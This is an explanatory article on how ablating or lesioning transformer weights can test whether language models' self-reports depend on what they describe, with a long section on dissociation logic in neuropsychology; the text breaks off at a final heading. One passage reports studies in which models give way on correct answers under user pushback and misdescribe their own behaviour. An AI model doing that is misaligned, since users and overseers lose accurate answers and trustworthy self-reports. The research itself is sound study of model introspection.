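# What lesion-style weight ablations can and cannot show about model self-knowledge

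## What is a lesion-style ablation, and what is self-knowledge in a language model?

In an ablation, a researcher replaces the output of one part of a neural network with zero, an average or a value from another input, and observes what changes. A weight lesion is a blunter version in which the researcher sets some of the network's weights (the numbers it learned in training) to zero and runs the damaged network as it is. The word "lesion" comes from neurology, where physicians since the nineteenth century have inferred what brain regions do from the abilities patients lose after a stroke or an injury.

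Language models can produce statements about themselves, such as that they are confident of an answer, can't read Basque, or are neural networks. Researchers have begun to remove parts of models to find out whether such statements depend on the things they describe. Sometimes a model still produces the statement after the removal, and there are several possible explanations. Telling them apart requires a clear account of what the parts of a model are and what it means to remove one.

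### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in a way that makes ablation easy to understand. Each layer takes the vector as input, computes something and adds the result to the vector rather than overwriting it. At any depth, the vector is therefore the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. This running sum is called the residual stream, and every token position has its own. Whatever a component adds stays in the sum unless a later component cancels it.

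Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer moves information between positions. It consists of heads that work in parallel and add their outputs separately, so an experimenter can remove one without removing the others. A head computes a query for the current token and a key for each token up to and including it. The match between the query and each key gives a score, and the softmax function turns these scores into proportions that sum to one. The head then blends the tokens' value vectors in those proportions and writes the result into the stream through an output matrix. The query and key matrices therefore determine which tokens the head draws from, and the value and output matrices determine what information it moves. An MLP layer processes each position separately.

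After the last layer the model converts the final vector into one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, the model picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. Since the final vector is a sum, each logit is a sum too, apart from a rescaling step just before the end:

logit = contribution of the embedding + contributions of all heads + contributions of all MLP layers

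Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, used this kind of decomposition to find which heads and MLP layers push the output towards the right answer to questions about medical terms. They note that it measures only a component's direct effect on the output, not its indirect effect through later layers.

### Something has to go in the gap

Every ablation replaces one value in a transformer with another, because the model can't run with a value missing. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average over a set of inputs, and resample ablation uses the component's value on some other input. Activation patching works like resample ablation, except that the experimenter chooses the other input deliberately. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in".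 The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves the output of one component, such as an MLP layer, and substitutes it into a run on the Colosseum prompt. If the logit for "Rome" falls and the logit for "Paris" rises, that layer carries information about the landmark. Both prompts are in English and a location completes both, so the swap leaves those features unchanged, whereas zeroing the layer would disturb them too.

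The choice of replacement value changes what the experiment tests. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. If every prompt in the reference set asks the model about itself, the average still carries the information that the question is about the model, so a component that only signals this will look unimportant. Zero ablation deletes that signal, but zero may be a value the component never takes in normal operation.

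Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can do harm. In deletion, later layers lose information they needed. In "spoofing", the replacement gives them false or incoherent information. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John", and searched for the constant that did the least damage for each component. For the median component, that constant did only 11.1% of the damage done by zero ablation, 17.7% of that done by resampling and 33.0% of that done by the mean. No constant carries information about the particular sentence, so the extra damage from zero or the mean must come from spoofing. On this task, nearly nine tenths of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation was an artefact of using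 zero. This is one narrow task in a small, old model, and the proportion will surely differ elsewhere.

More recent work raises the same concern. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, treat zero, mean and resample ablation as different doses of a single intervention, with the dose size left to chance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) adds that the choice of metric and reference distribution also affects the outcome, and that researchers often leave these choices implicit too.

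### Zeroing the weights

An activation ablation can be limited to chosen tokens, while a weight lesion affects every token of every prompt. Suppose we want to test whether a model can report a concept that was active three lines earlier. With an activation ablation, we can disturb a head only on the earlier lines and leave it intact when the model answers. With a weight lesion, the head is missing while the model forms the state representing the concept, processes the question and writes its reply. If the reply changes, the lesion may have destroyed either the state or the model's means of reporting it.

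A lesion can also affect a model's output indirectly, because each word the model writes becomes part of its input. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, zeroed parts of the weight matrices of five models with about a billion parameters each, and scored 112,426 outputs for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. One model with a damaged key matrix, asked to describe a boy pushing a girl, wrote "The boy is pushing the girl" again and again, each repetition making the next more likely. The lesion is not the only cause of such loops. Roll and colleagues had the models always choose the most probable token, which encourages loops, and in open-ended writing the group of symptoms that includes looping was nearly as common in intact models (32.3%) as in lesioned ones (33.4%). Still, every word after the first in a lesioned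 model's answer is partly a response to its own damaged prose.

"Removing a head" also means different things depending on which matrix is zeroed. Zeroing the output matrix or the value matrix stops the head from adding anything to the stream. Zeroing the query matrix or the key matrix makes every score zero, so softmax gives every visible token equal weight and the head writes the plain average of the value vectors. This holds exactly only in models without bias terms, the added constants that would survive the lesion. Saikumar and Varghese (2025) show in *GatePrune* that, in general, attention approaches uniformity as the coupling between queries and keys weakens, but nothing in the coupling limits the size of the remaining average. Some researchers disable heads this way deliberately. *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*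 (2024) sets a head's scores to zero for selected tokens, so that the head can no longer single out the informative word. If a self-report needed only the gist of the conversation, the average might be enough.

Roll and colleagues lesioned seven matrices per layer and tentatively found that query and key damage produce similar symptoms, as do value and output damage. When the lesion is complete, the algebra guarantees this. It also guarantees that zeroing any one of the three matrices in these models' MLP layers makes the layer's output zero, because the layer multiplies the outputs of two of them together and passes the product through the third. The seven complete lesions therefore have only three distinct effects. Partial lesions do differ from one another, and partial damage to queries or keys also changes the scale of the attention scores. To check the choice of zero, Roll and colleagues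 also replaced weights in one model with the average weight of the matrix and got similar behaviour. This check is weaker than it looks because the averages are so close to zero that the replacement had about 0.2% of the magnitude of the original weights, making it almost the same lesion.

The line between weight ablation and activation ablation isn't sharp, either. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search that knocks out attention heads by zeroing what each one passes to the output matrix, at every position of the prompt and answer. This is technically an activation ablation, but it has the same effect as permanently zeroing the head's entire share of the output matrix. These head knockouts produced fewer degenerate answers than the weight lesions they were compared with, so how much is removed probably matters more than whether the method is called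 a weight or an activation ablation.

### Direct and total effect

Suppose an attention head A adds 4 to the logit for "yes", and a later MLP layer B takes A's output as part of its input. Everything else in the model adds 1. The table shows how the logit changes when we zero A, for two versions of B. For each version, we first hold B's output at its old value, then let B recompute its output without A.

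| | B adds half of A's contribution | B subtracts half of A's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 1 + 4 + 2 = 7 | 1 + 4 − 2 = 3 |
| A zeroed, B held fixed | 1 + 0 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 0 − 2 = −1 |
| A zeroed, B free to respond | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
| Direct effect | −4 | −4 |
| Total effect | −6 | −2 |

The direct effect is the change in the output when everything except A keeps its old value. The total effect is the change when later components also respond to the ablation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) took both definitions from causal inference and showed that an ordinary ablation measures the total effect. The direct effect is −4 in both columns, but an experimenter who only ablates would judge A three times as important in the left column as in the right. Later components often offset an ablation, a phenomenon known as self-repair.

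McGrath and colleagues also note that a component can directly affect the output only at the token position where the output appears. Information from earlier positions must first pass through at least one attention head. A concept that was active while the model processed the user's question therefore has no direct effect on the model's later answer about it. The information must reach the answer through a chain of components, called the reporting pathway.

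### Three kinds of self-report

Some self-reports concern a passing internal state, such as a concept that is active right now or a word the model was about to produce. Others concern what the model knows or can do, such as whether it can name the capital of Chad or how likely its answer is to be right. Still others are facts the model learned in training, just as it learned facts about France. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) gives the example of a model that calls itself a transformer-based language model because it was trained to. That statement is true, but we shouldn't expect it to change when a researcher destroys half of the attention heads, because the model didn't learn it by examining them.

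Reports about knowledge and ability are harder to classify because they could work like either of the other two kinds. They might depend on the same machinery that would produce the answer, or on a separate estimate. Lindsey describes an earlier case study in which the mechanism that detects whether a name is familiar to the model appeared to run separately from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about the person. An ablation that removed the facts could then leave the model still reporting that it knows them. For lesion experiments, self-knowledge means a self-report that is accurate because it depends on the thing reported, which excludes lucky guesses and memorised descriptions.

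### Concept injection

One can also test for dependence by adding a state instead of removing one. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, did this with the company's Claude models. To obtain a vector that stands for a concept, Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered the request "Tell me about" followed by a word, then subtracted the average activations for a hundred other words. In each trial, Lindsey told the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so on half of the trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On injection trials, Lindsey added the vector to the residual stream from just before that question until the end of the answer. A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent and the model said it detected an injected thought before or while naming the concept. If the model named the concept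 first, it could have inferred the injection from the word it had just written.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded on about 20% of trials when the vector was injected at the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, and at a favourable strength. In 100 control runs without an injection, it never claimed to detect anything. To check whether the vectors simply made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey also injected them during unrelated questions whose correct answer is no. The model did not say yes more often. The ability is fragile, however. When the prompt asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, its answers suggested awareness of the injection in just 2 of 50 trials. Later studies have traced which components these reports depend on.

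Lindsey proposes four criteria for calling a report introspective, including accuracy, grounding and internality. Accuracy requires that the description be correct. Grounding requires that the description depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have produced a different description. Ablation tests grounding most directly, because it removes a state, whereas injection adds one. Internality requires that the state influence the report inside the model, not through text the model has already written. Weight lesions make internality hard to establish, because a lesioned model that reports a fault may have inferred it from its own garbled sentences, as any reader could.

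The last criterion, metacognitive representation, is the most demanding. Suppose researchers stimulated neurons that push a model towards the word "love" and asked what it was thinking about. The model might begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" because of the push. That answer would be accurate, grounded and internal, even though nothing in the model registered the state before the word came out. Lindsey therefore wants the report to derive from an internal representation of being in that state. Asking whether the model notices an injected thought tests this indirectly, because a push towards "love" doesn't by itself produce a "yes". Lindsey concedes that the experiments don't demonstrate such representations directly.

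Researchers define introspection differently. Song and colleagues, whose definition Lindsey discusses with approval, count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider without special knowledge could use with a similar amount of computation. A lesion alone can't show whether a process meets that standard, because the test requires a comparison with an outside observer.

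None of these criteria involves consciousness. Higher-order theories hold that a mind is conscious of a state only if it represents that state to itself, so evidence for metacognitive representation would matter a great deal. On theories that tie consciousness to biology, it might not matter at all. Ablations can't determine which theory is true. They can measure whether information about a state reaches the model's statement about that state, and through which components, and the answer doesn't depend on the theory.

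## What could an unchanged self-report mean?

Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether it can multiply three-digit numbers, and still answers "yes" after a researcher removes some of its attention heads. If those heads did the multiplying, the model can no longer multiply these numbers, and the unchanged answer is a failure of self-knowledge. But the researcher may have removed heads suspected of carrying information about the skill to the answer, leaving the skill itself intact. Then "yes" is still true, and the result suggests only that the model didn't need those heads to give that answer.

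The researcher has to test the damaged model on multiplication problems before calling its unchanged report a failure. If the model solves them, the lesion missed the skill and the report is correct. If it fails them but still claims it can multiply, the report is false, whatever circuit produced it. An unchanged report after a lesion to the reporting pathway is harder to interpret, because several different circuits would produce the same result.

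In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to report a single neuron's activation at a given word, which experimenters can measure directly to check the report. The report was also a number, produced by a small readout added to the last layer. On new text, the reports correlated strongly with the real activations. They then overwrote the neuron's value while the model ran. For late-layer neurons at words well before the question, the correlation between the report and the new value fell to chance. The models had apparently learned to estimate the neuron's usual activation from context. The reports followed the new value well only for some early-layer neurons at words close to the question, with correlations as high as 0.86.

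A model's self-reports can keep up with changes in its behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained a model to explain its own behaviour while that behaviour was changing. The model's explanations came to fit its current behaviour better than its original behaviour, as long as at least 70% of the training labels agreed with what it currently did. At 60% or less, the explanations fitted neither.

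### Five circuits under one lesion

The five circuits below are hypothetical. In each, a researcher asks the model whether it has some skill. The report margin is the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no", and a margin of 2 makes "yes" about seven times as likely as "no". The lesion sets component A to zero.

| Circuit | Rule for the margin | Intact | A removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | B, with B = 2 | 2 | 2 |
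| Redundancy | min(2, A + B), with A = B = 2 | min(2, 4) = 2 | min(2, 2) = 2 |
| Self-repair | A + B, with A = 2 and B = max(0, 2 − A) | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Counterweight | A + B + C, with A = B = 2 and C = −A | 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 | 0 + 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Fixed answer | always 2 | 2 | 2 |

Under independence, A never affected the margin. B may still carry information about the skill, so the report could be self-knowledge based on B instead of A.

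Under redundancy, A and B each supply everything the answer needs, and the cap of 2 discards the surplus. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies a standard example from the philosophy of causation to neural networks. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time would suggest that neither broke it. In Mueller's neural version, two neurons each push a third close to its maximum. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet shown this in a large language model, where the effects of several components usually add up and each is measurable. The hard cap is therefore the least realistic part of the table.

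Under self-repair, B contributes nothing until A is removed. In the rock-throwing version, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle first, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Mueller writes that ablating single components would find the first cause and miss the backup. That is true if the backup compensates for only part of the loss. In the toy circuit, B compensates for all of it, so removing A alone reveals neither component. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a search that removes a main circuit to find components that looked unimportant while that circuit was intact.

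In the counterweight circuit, A raises the margin by 2 and C lowers it by 2, so together they contribute nothing. When A is ablated, C's contribution also falls to zero, and no other component takes over A's role. Ahmad and colleagues argue that what looks like self-repair is really this kind of effect, in which a component responds to a signal at the same fixed rate before and after the ablation. For any value of A between 0 and 2, B in the self-repair circuit equals 2 − A, as does the sum of B and C in the counterweight circuit. A researcher who treated B and C as one component would therefore see the same behaviour in both circuits over that range.

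An unchanged self-report could be a fixed answer that doesn't draw on the model's internal state. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found reports close to this. They asked nine models from six labs how often they would do various things, such as dropping a correct answer when a user pushes back, and then measured how often they did. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would give way 0% of the time on every subject. Across all nine evaluations, the models' predictions from a description of the situation correlated with their behaviour at only 0.04. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but their answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their own behaviour at least as well (0.28).

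A model that answers from a general theory of AI assistants will give the same answer after any lesion that leaves the theory intact. But some of the constancy comes from how the question is asked. When Blandfort and Pawar asked which of two situations would bring out more of a behaviour, which ruled out a flat denial, the correlation rose from 0.04 to 0.22.

If A is instead the skill itself, and the model now fails the multiplication problems, the unchanged "yes" is false in all five circuits. In the self-repair circuit, compensation causes the false report by restoring a "yes" that should have disappeared.

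### Incomplete lesions and coarse measures

An unchanged self-report also has two more ordinary explanations, which apply to every circuit. The first is that the lesion left enough of its target working. An attention head with a zeroed query matrix, for example, can no longer select words but can still write an average of them. A skill or signal may also be spread over more components than the researcher removed. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports experiments on Gemma 3 27B that disrupted the model's assessment of its own answer, then restored the original activations at single token positions. Restoring one position brought back part of the stated confidence, and restoring another brought back nearly all of it. The paper concludes that retrieving a stored estimate is probably one of several overlapping mechanisms. A lesion that blocked only one of them might barely change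 the stated confidence.

Tang and colleagues admit that this problem affects their test. Overwriting a neuron shows whether a report depends on it only if the change reaches the end of the network, and self-repair might cancel the change before then. The test also assumes that the neuron carries the whole signal. It could therefore understate how much a report depends on what it describes.

The other mundane explanation is that the measure was too coarse to detect a change. If a lesion cuts the logit margin of "yes" over "no" from 2 to 1, the probability of "yes" falls from 88% to 73%, but a model that always picks the likelier word still says yes. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found an example of this problem in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. They injected a concept while the model processed the first part of a conversation, removed the vector,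 and only then asked about an injection. The probability of "yes" was 0.3%, against 0.2% with no injection, so anyone reading the answers would have seen only denials. But when they converted the vectors at intermediate layers into word probabilities, as the model does after its last layer, a clear signal of the injection appeared. It peaked around layers 58 to 62 of 64 and then dropped sharply. Adding a document that explained how a model might have access to its earlier states raised the probability of "yes" to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one.

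Even the probability of "yes" can barely move when the logits change a lot. If the margin (the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit) rises by 3, the probability of "yes" goes from 0.03% to 0.7% when the margin starts at −8, and from 18% to 82% when it starts at −1.5. The forum post *Introspection or entropy?* uses this point against the control questions in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Counting the "yes" answers to unrelated questions could miss a large shift in the logits behind a very confident "no", which comparing margins would reveal.

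### When the report does change

If the model now says it can't multiply, the lesion may have destroyed the skill or cut it off from the self-report. Even an undamaged model can have a skill without reporting on it accurately. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to choose products for 100 fictitious characters, each with hidden weights on five attributes such as noise and price. They also asked the model to state the weights it was using, which they never trained it to do. At an early checkpoint, its choices already matched the hidden weights well (a correlation of 0.82), but the weights it stated correlated only weakly with those its choices implied (0.25). By a later checkpoint, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

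Atkinson and colleagues then removed the added weights layer by layer and tracked choices and reports separately. The later checkpoint responded to the removals five or six layers earlier in the network than the early one. The researchers suggest that the model can describe a preference only if it stores it early enough in the network for its existing verbalization mechanisms to use. If so, the early checkpoint had the preferences but could not access them for its reports. A lesion could leave a model in the same position, and only a separate test of its choices would show that the preferences remained.

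Damage to language is easier to spot but can still distort a score. Roll and colleagues zeroed the key matrices in the first 13 layers of a small Gemma model, and its answers shrank to about a tenth of their normal length. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen weights left the length unchanged. When they instead zeroed one of the MLP matrices in those layers, the model produced only punctuation. Such a model no longer claims that it can multiply, because it no longer produces words.

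A lesion might also push every answer towards "yes" or "no". *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) showed that such a shift can look convincingly like detection. The researchers injected concepts into Llama 3.1 8B and asked whether it had detected one. After adjusting for the model's usual preference for "no", they got 97.3% accuracy with strong injections at the first layer. But those injections raised the margin of "yes" over "no" by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Over 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999. However, the model could also identify which of ten sentences contained an injection up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, and a general push towards "yes" can't explain that.

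*Introspection or entropy?* proposes that injections mostly make models less certain, so that a confident "no" moves towards "yes" and vice versa. In tests on 14 open models, the margin between "yes" and "no" before the injection largely predicted how far the answer to a question would move. Averaged over the models, the detection question moved no more than the factual ones, although in individual models the difference was as large as 4 logits in one direction and nearly 3 in the other. If lesions also make models less certain, a model that confidently claimed a skill will seem to lose confidence in it after almost any damage. The right controls are then unrelated questions that the intact model answers with equal confidence.

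A changed report might also reflect only a general sense that something is odd. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition in which the wording of the prompt, rather than an injection into the model's activations, pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often called these trials injections, even when instructed to distinguish the two. A lesioned model's report that something is wrong with it could be a reaction to any unusual state, including one that a strange prompt could cause.

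### Causal bypassing

A self-report can change to something true without depending on the state it describes. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, named this problem causal bypassing. An intervention alters a state and also, by a separate route, leads the model to report the new state correctly. Suppose researchers train a model to make risky choices and it then calls itself risk-seeking. The report may depend on the new disposition. Or the training data may have produced both the disposition and a stored belief about it, and the belief would remain if the disposition were removed.

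Lesions are open to the same objection. Suppose a component does the multiplying and also pushes the model towards answering "yes" whenever a question contains the word "multiply". Removing the component removes both the skill and the push. When asked whether it can multiply, the model now switches to "no", which is correct, but the push never depended on whether it could multiply.

Morris and Plunkett recommend interventions that alter a state and could plausibly produce a true report only through that state. They thought concept injection qualified, at least for the question of whether an injection had happened, because a vector for text in capitals has nothing to do with the idea of being injected. A commenter replied with a story about a playwright who bets on working the word "aardvark" into a play. The playwright writes a scene in which a surgeon stimulates a patient's brain and the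 patient says, "Yes, I see an aardvark." The playwright sees no aardvark and only needed the "yes" to lead up to the word. An injected vector might similarly incline a model to mention a concept, and the model might say "yes" only because it leads up to that mention.

Lindsey then ran a version in which the model could also talk about a concept of its choice if it answered no, which removes much of the incentive to say yes. The results were similar. The commenter accepted this as decent evidence but still wanted more experiments, and Morris and Plunkett added a note to their post that even the detection question might have the same problem.

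Tang and colleagues also use the term "bypassing" for their neuron reports, in cases where the report stayed the same after the neuron was overwritten. They reduced it by overwriting the neuron during training as well and rewarding the model for reporting the new value. Atkinson and colleagues looked for bypassing by comparing the weights that mattered for a model's choices with those that mattered for its reports. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns, the overlap averaged 0.34 in models with accurate reports and 0.08 in models without. Some accurate models had little overlap. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are accurate but come from a process unrelated to the one behind its choices. They also warn that low overlap is weak evidence of this.

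### Reports that follow the prompt

A model could also produce its self-report from the prompt without using its internal state. Konrad (2026), in *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, argues that accuracy can't rule this out. Such a prompt-bound report depends only on the context, the examples in the prompt and the name of the intervention, whereas a grounded report depends on the state. Suppose a researcher records how often a grounded model gives each answer in each context, with the intervention held fixed. A second mechanism could draw its answers from that record without using the state. The two would be equally accurate in every context, and no amount of observation would distinguish them. To tell them apart, a researcher has to vary the state and the prompt independently and see which one the report follows.

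Konrad tried this on three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with vectors for joy, anger, fear and calm. The procedure had three steps:

1. Add the joy vector, ask the model how it feels, and save the answer. Do the same with anger.
2. Remove the vectors and ask the model to predict what it would say under joy. In the prompt, include four example answers that really came from anger, without saying so.
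3. Measure how many content words the prediction shares with the anger answer and how many with the joy answer, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtract the second score from the first.

Konrad calls this measure source pull, and a positive value means that the prediction followed the misleading examples. Without examples, source pull was slightly negative in all three models (−0.012 to −0.025). With them, it rose to 0.030 in Qwen, 0.044 in Gemma and 0.114 in Llama. Telling the models where the examples came from and instructing them to ignore the content brought source pull back to about zero. When the prompt falsely presented the same examples as joy answers, source pull was clearly positive in Gemma and Llama but not in Qwen.

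These effects are small. An answer produced under the joy vector scores between −0.75 and −0.96, so even Llama's shift covers only about 14% of the possible range. Counting shared words is also a crude way to compare feelings, especially when one of Llama's answers under anger was that it is a computer program and has no emotions. A more serious limitation is that the joy state exists only in a separate run, so the model making the prediction has no such state to use, and relying on the examples is a sensible way to answer. The experiment shows that prompts can steer reports about hypothetical states, which is weaker evidence about reports on a state the model is in.

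The same design can be used with lesions, where the damage is present while the model answers. A researcher could run the intact and lesioned models with no examples, with examples of a model claiming the skill, and with examples of a model denying it. If the answers follow the examples and never differ between the two models, the unchanged report provides little evidence about the removed component, because the answer came from the prompt.

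## What do single and double dissociations prove about the brain?

Neuropsychologists also face the problem that several possible circuits could explain one result, and they have far less control than researchers who ablate a model's weights. They can't choose where the damage falls, and they have seldom tested the patient before the injury, so they compare the patient's abilities with one another. If damage impairs one task and spares another, that is a single dissociation. A model that could no longer multiply but still reported that it could would show a single dissociation between a skill and a self-report.

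### Why a single dissociation is weak evidence

When damage impairs one task and spares another, both tasks may still depend on the same part of the brain, with the impaired task needing more from it. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a person with a damaged knee who can walk normally but can't run. Both activities use the knee, but running may demand more of it.

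Karl Lashley found something similar in rats, as Davies (2010) recounts in *Double Dissociation*. Destroying more than 15% of a rat's cortex, in any region, seriously disturbed its ability to run a complex maze, but rats could still run a simpler maze after lesions of up to 50%. Lashley concluded that a damaged area can fail at complex functions and still manage simple ones, not that complex and simple mazes depend on separate centres.

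The table below gives two made-up performance curves for a single system that does both tasks. The columns show how much of its capacity is left after damage, and the cells show the percentage of correct answers.

| Capacity left | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task I | 100 | 98 | 95 | 10 | 2 |
| Task II | 100 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 |

A patient with 60% of the capacity left scores 95 on Task I and 60 on Task II. Both tasks use the same system, but the scores make it look as if the damage hit a separate system for Task II and missed one for Task I. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice (1988) called such a pattern a resource artefact. It requires only that damage reduces a resource the tasks need in different amounts. Testing healthy people might not expose the artefact, because an intact system scores 100 on both tasks.

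The same explanation could apply when a model still claims a skill after ablation has removed it. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes many correct steps, while answering "yes" when asked whether it can multiply them takes one token. We should therefore expect the "yes" to survive more damage, even if both use the same components.

### Teuber's second patient

The neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber raised this problem in 1955. Damage to the temporal lobes impairs the ability to tell visual patterns apart. If the same patients can still tell objects apart by touch, the visual task may just be more vulnerable to brain damage. To rule this out, Teuber wanted a second patient, with damage in a different place, who could do the visual task but not the tactile one. He called the combined pattern a double dissociation.

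The best-known pair comes from research on memory. In the dominant model of the 1960s, information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. After surgeons removed parts of both medial temporal lobes from a patient known as HM, he could not commit new events to long-term memory. He could still repeat six digits forwards and five backwards. This fitted the model, since HM might have lost only the later stage.

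A severe head injury had damaged the left parietal lobe of another patient, KF. When given two digits, KF could recall only the first, but he learned new pairs of words normally. If information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory, his long-term memory should have failed too. When Elizabeth Warrington first described the case to Shallice, he told her that it was "theoretically impossible", but they later published it together.

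Neither patient alone would have been enough to reject the old model, in which information reaches long-term memory through the store that people use to repeat digits. HM's memory fit that model. KF could learn word pairs but struggled to repeat digits, which might have meant only that repeating digits needs more of a shared memory system. HM makes that explanation untenable, because his digit span was intact while his long-term memory failed. Psychologists moved towards models in which information can reach long-term memory without passing through that store.

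Teuber wrote that "conclusive proof" of separate functions required a double dissociation. Others soon objected to the word "proof". Lawrence Weiskrantz wrote in 1968 that the inference was logically insufficient, and later called it a pragmatic argument, but no less valuable for being one.

### What Shallice allowed

Shallice showed that some apparent double dissociations are still resource artefacts. Suppose that, in the table, patient A has 60% of capacity left and patient B has 40%. A scores 95 on Task I and 60 on Task II, while B scores 10 and 40. A does much better on Task I and B on Task II, yet both have the same system, damaged to different degrees. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, calls this a weak double dissociation and notes that artificial neural networks produce it rather easily.

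To exclude the artefact, we have to compare the patients on each task rather than the tasks within each patient. Here A beats B on both. Shallice's stricter pattern requires A to beat B on Task I and B to beat A on Task II. A single resource can't produce this if having more of it never makes performance worse:

1. A beats B on Task I, so A must have more of the resource left.
2. A then does at least as well as B on Task II.
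3. But B beats A on Task II, which contradicts step 2.

Two patients with reading disorders seem to meet this standard. Bullinaria cites KT, who read 100% of regular words and of invented words but only 47% of irregular words, such as "pint", which doesn't rhyme with "mint". WB read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. The scores cross unless WB did much worse on irregular words than on real words overall.

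Even then, Shallice did not think that separate systems followed automatically. The two tasks may share most of their components and differ in a few. Or both may use the same two modules, with one task relying more on the first and the other more on the second, so that partial damage to either module produces half of the pattern. A double dissociation can also occur without modules. One patient may be blind at 9 degrees from the centre of the visual field and another at 15 degrees, but the cells that serve the two places belong to one continuous map.

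Chater makes a similar point with athletes. A badly placed blister might stop a javelin thrower from throwing but not a shot-putter from putting the shot, and a blister elsewhere might do the reverse. This double dissociation is no reason to believe that the motor system has a javelin module. Chater concludes that researchers have to judge each case on its merits, together with other evidence, and can't rely on double dissociation as a general principle.

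Dunn and Kirsner went further than Shallice by dropping the assumption that having more of a resource never makes performance worse. For instance, a very fluent reader may find it harder to name the ink colour of a colour word, because the word interferes. Weaker reading could then lower a patient's reading score but raise their ink-naming score, so two patients could each do better than the other on one task even though they differed only in reading ability.

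What a single process can't produce is a mixture of both relationships. Suppose three patients score as follows:

| | Patient A | Patient B | Patient C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task I | 30 | 60 | 80 |
| Task II | 30 | 60 | 40 |

Both scores rise from A to B, but from B to C the Task I score rises while the Task II score falls. Suppose both scores depended on one underlying quantity, and each either always rose or always fell as that quantity increased. Task I would then put the patients in the order A, B, C, and the Task II score would have to keep rising or keep falling along that order, which it doesn't. Dunn and Kirsner called this pattern a reversed association. Kadlec and van Rooij describe it as a stronger version of double dissociation, sufficient to infer at least two processes. It doesn't identify the processes, and they needn't be modules with one task each. It also requires at least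 three patients or conditions, which are hard to find in a clinic but easy to create by lesioning copies of a network.

### When is an ability spared?

All these patterns depend on calling some scores normal and others impaired. Suppose a score counts as impaired when it is more than two standard deviations below the healthy average. A patient who scores 1.9 standard deviations below average on one task and 2.1 below on another then has one "spared" and one "impaired" ability, although the scores are nearly the same. A score that doesn't meet the cutoff for impairment doesn't show that the ability is normal.

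John Crawford, Paul Garthwaite and a colleague proposed in 2003 that a dissociation should also require a statistically significant difference between the patient's two scores. How large a difference must be depends on how closely the tasks go together in healthy people. If both scores are in standard deviations from the healthy average, and the correlation between the tasks is *r*, then

standard deviation of the difference = √(2 − 2*r*)

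With a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores is 1. The patient above has a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which is not unusual. A patient at −0.5 and −3 has a difference of 2.5, which is rare. With a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of the difference is only about 0.45, so a smaller gap would be unusual. Crawford and Garthwaite later published an improved test for comparing a single patient with a sample of healthy people, the Revised Standardized Difference Test.

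The test also matters for Shallice's condition. Davies notes that two patients can each have one normal and one impaired score, with a significant gap between those scores, without differing significantly from each other on both tasks. A resource artefact could then still explain the results. Whether each patient does significantly better than the other on a different task therefore matters more than whether their better scores are in the normal range.

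### What the inference takes for granted

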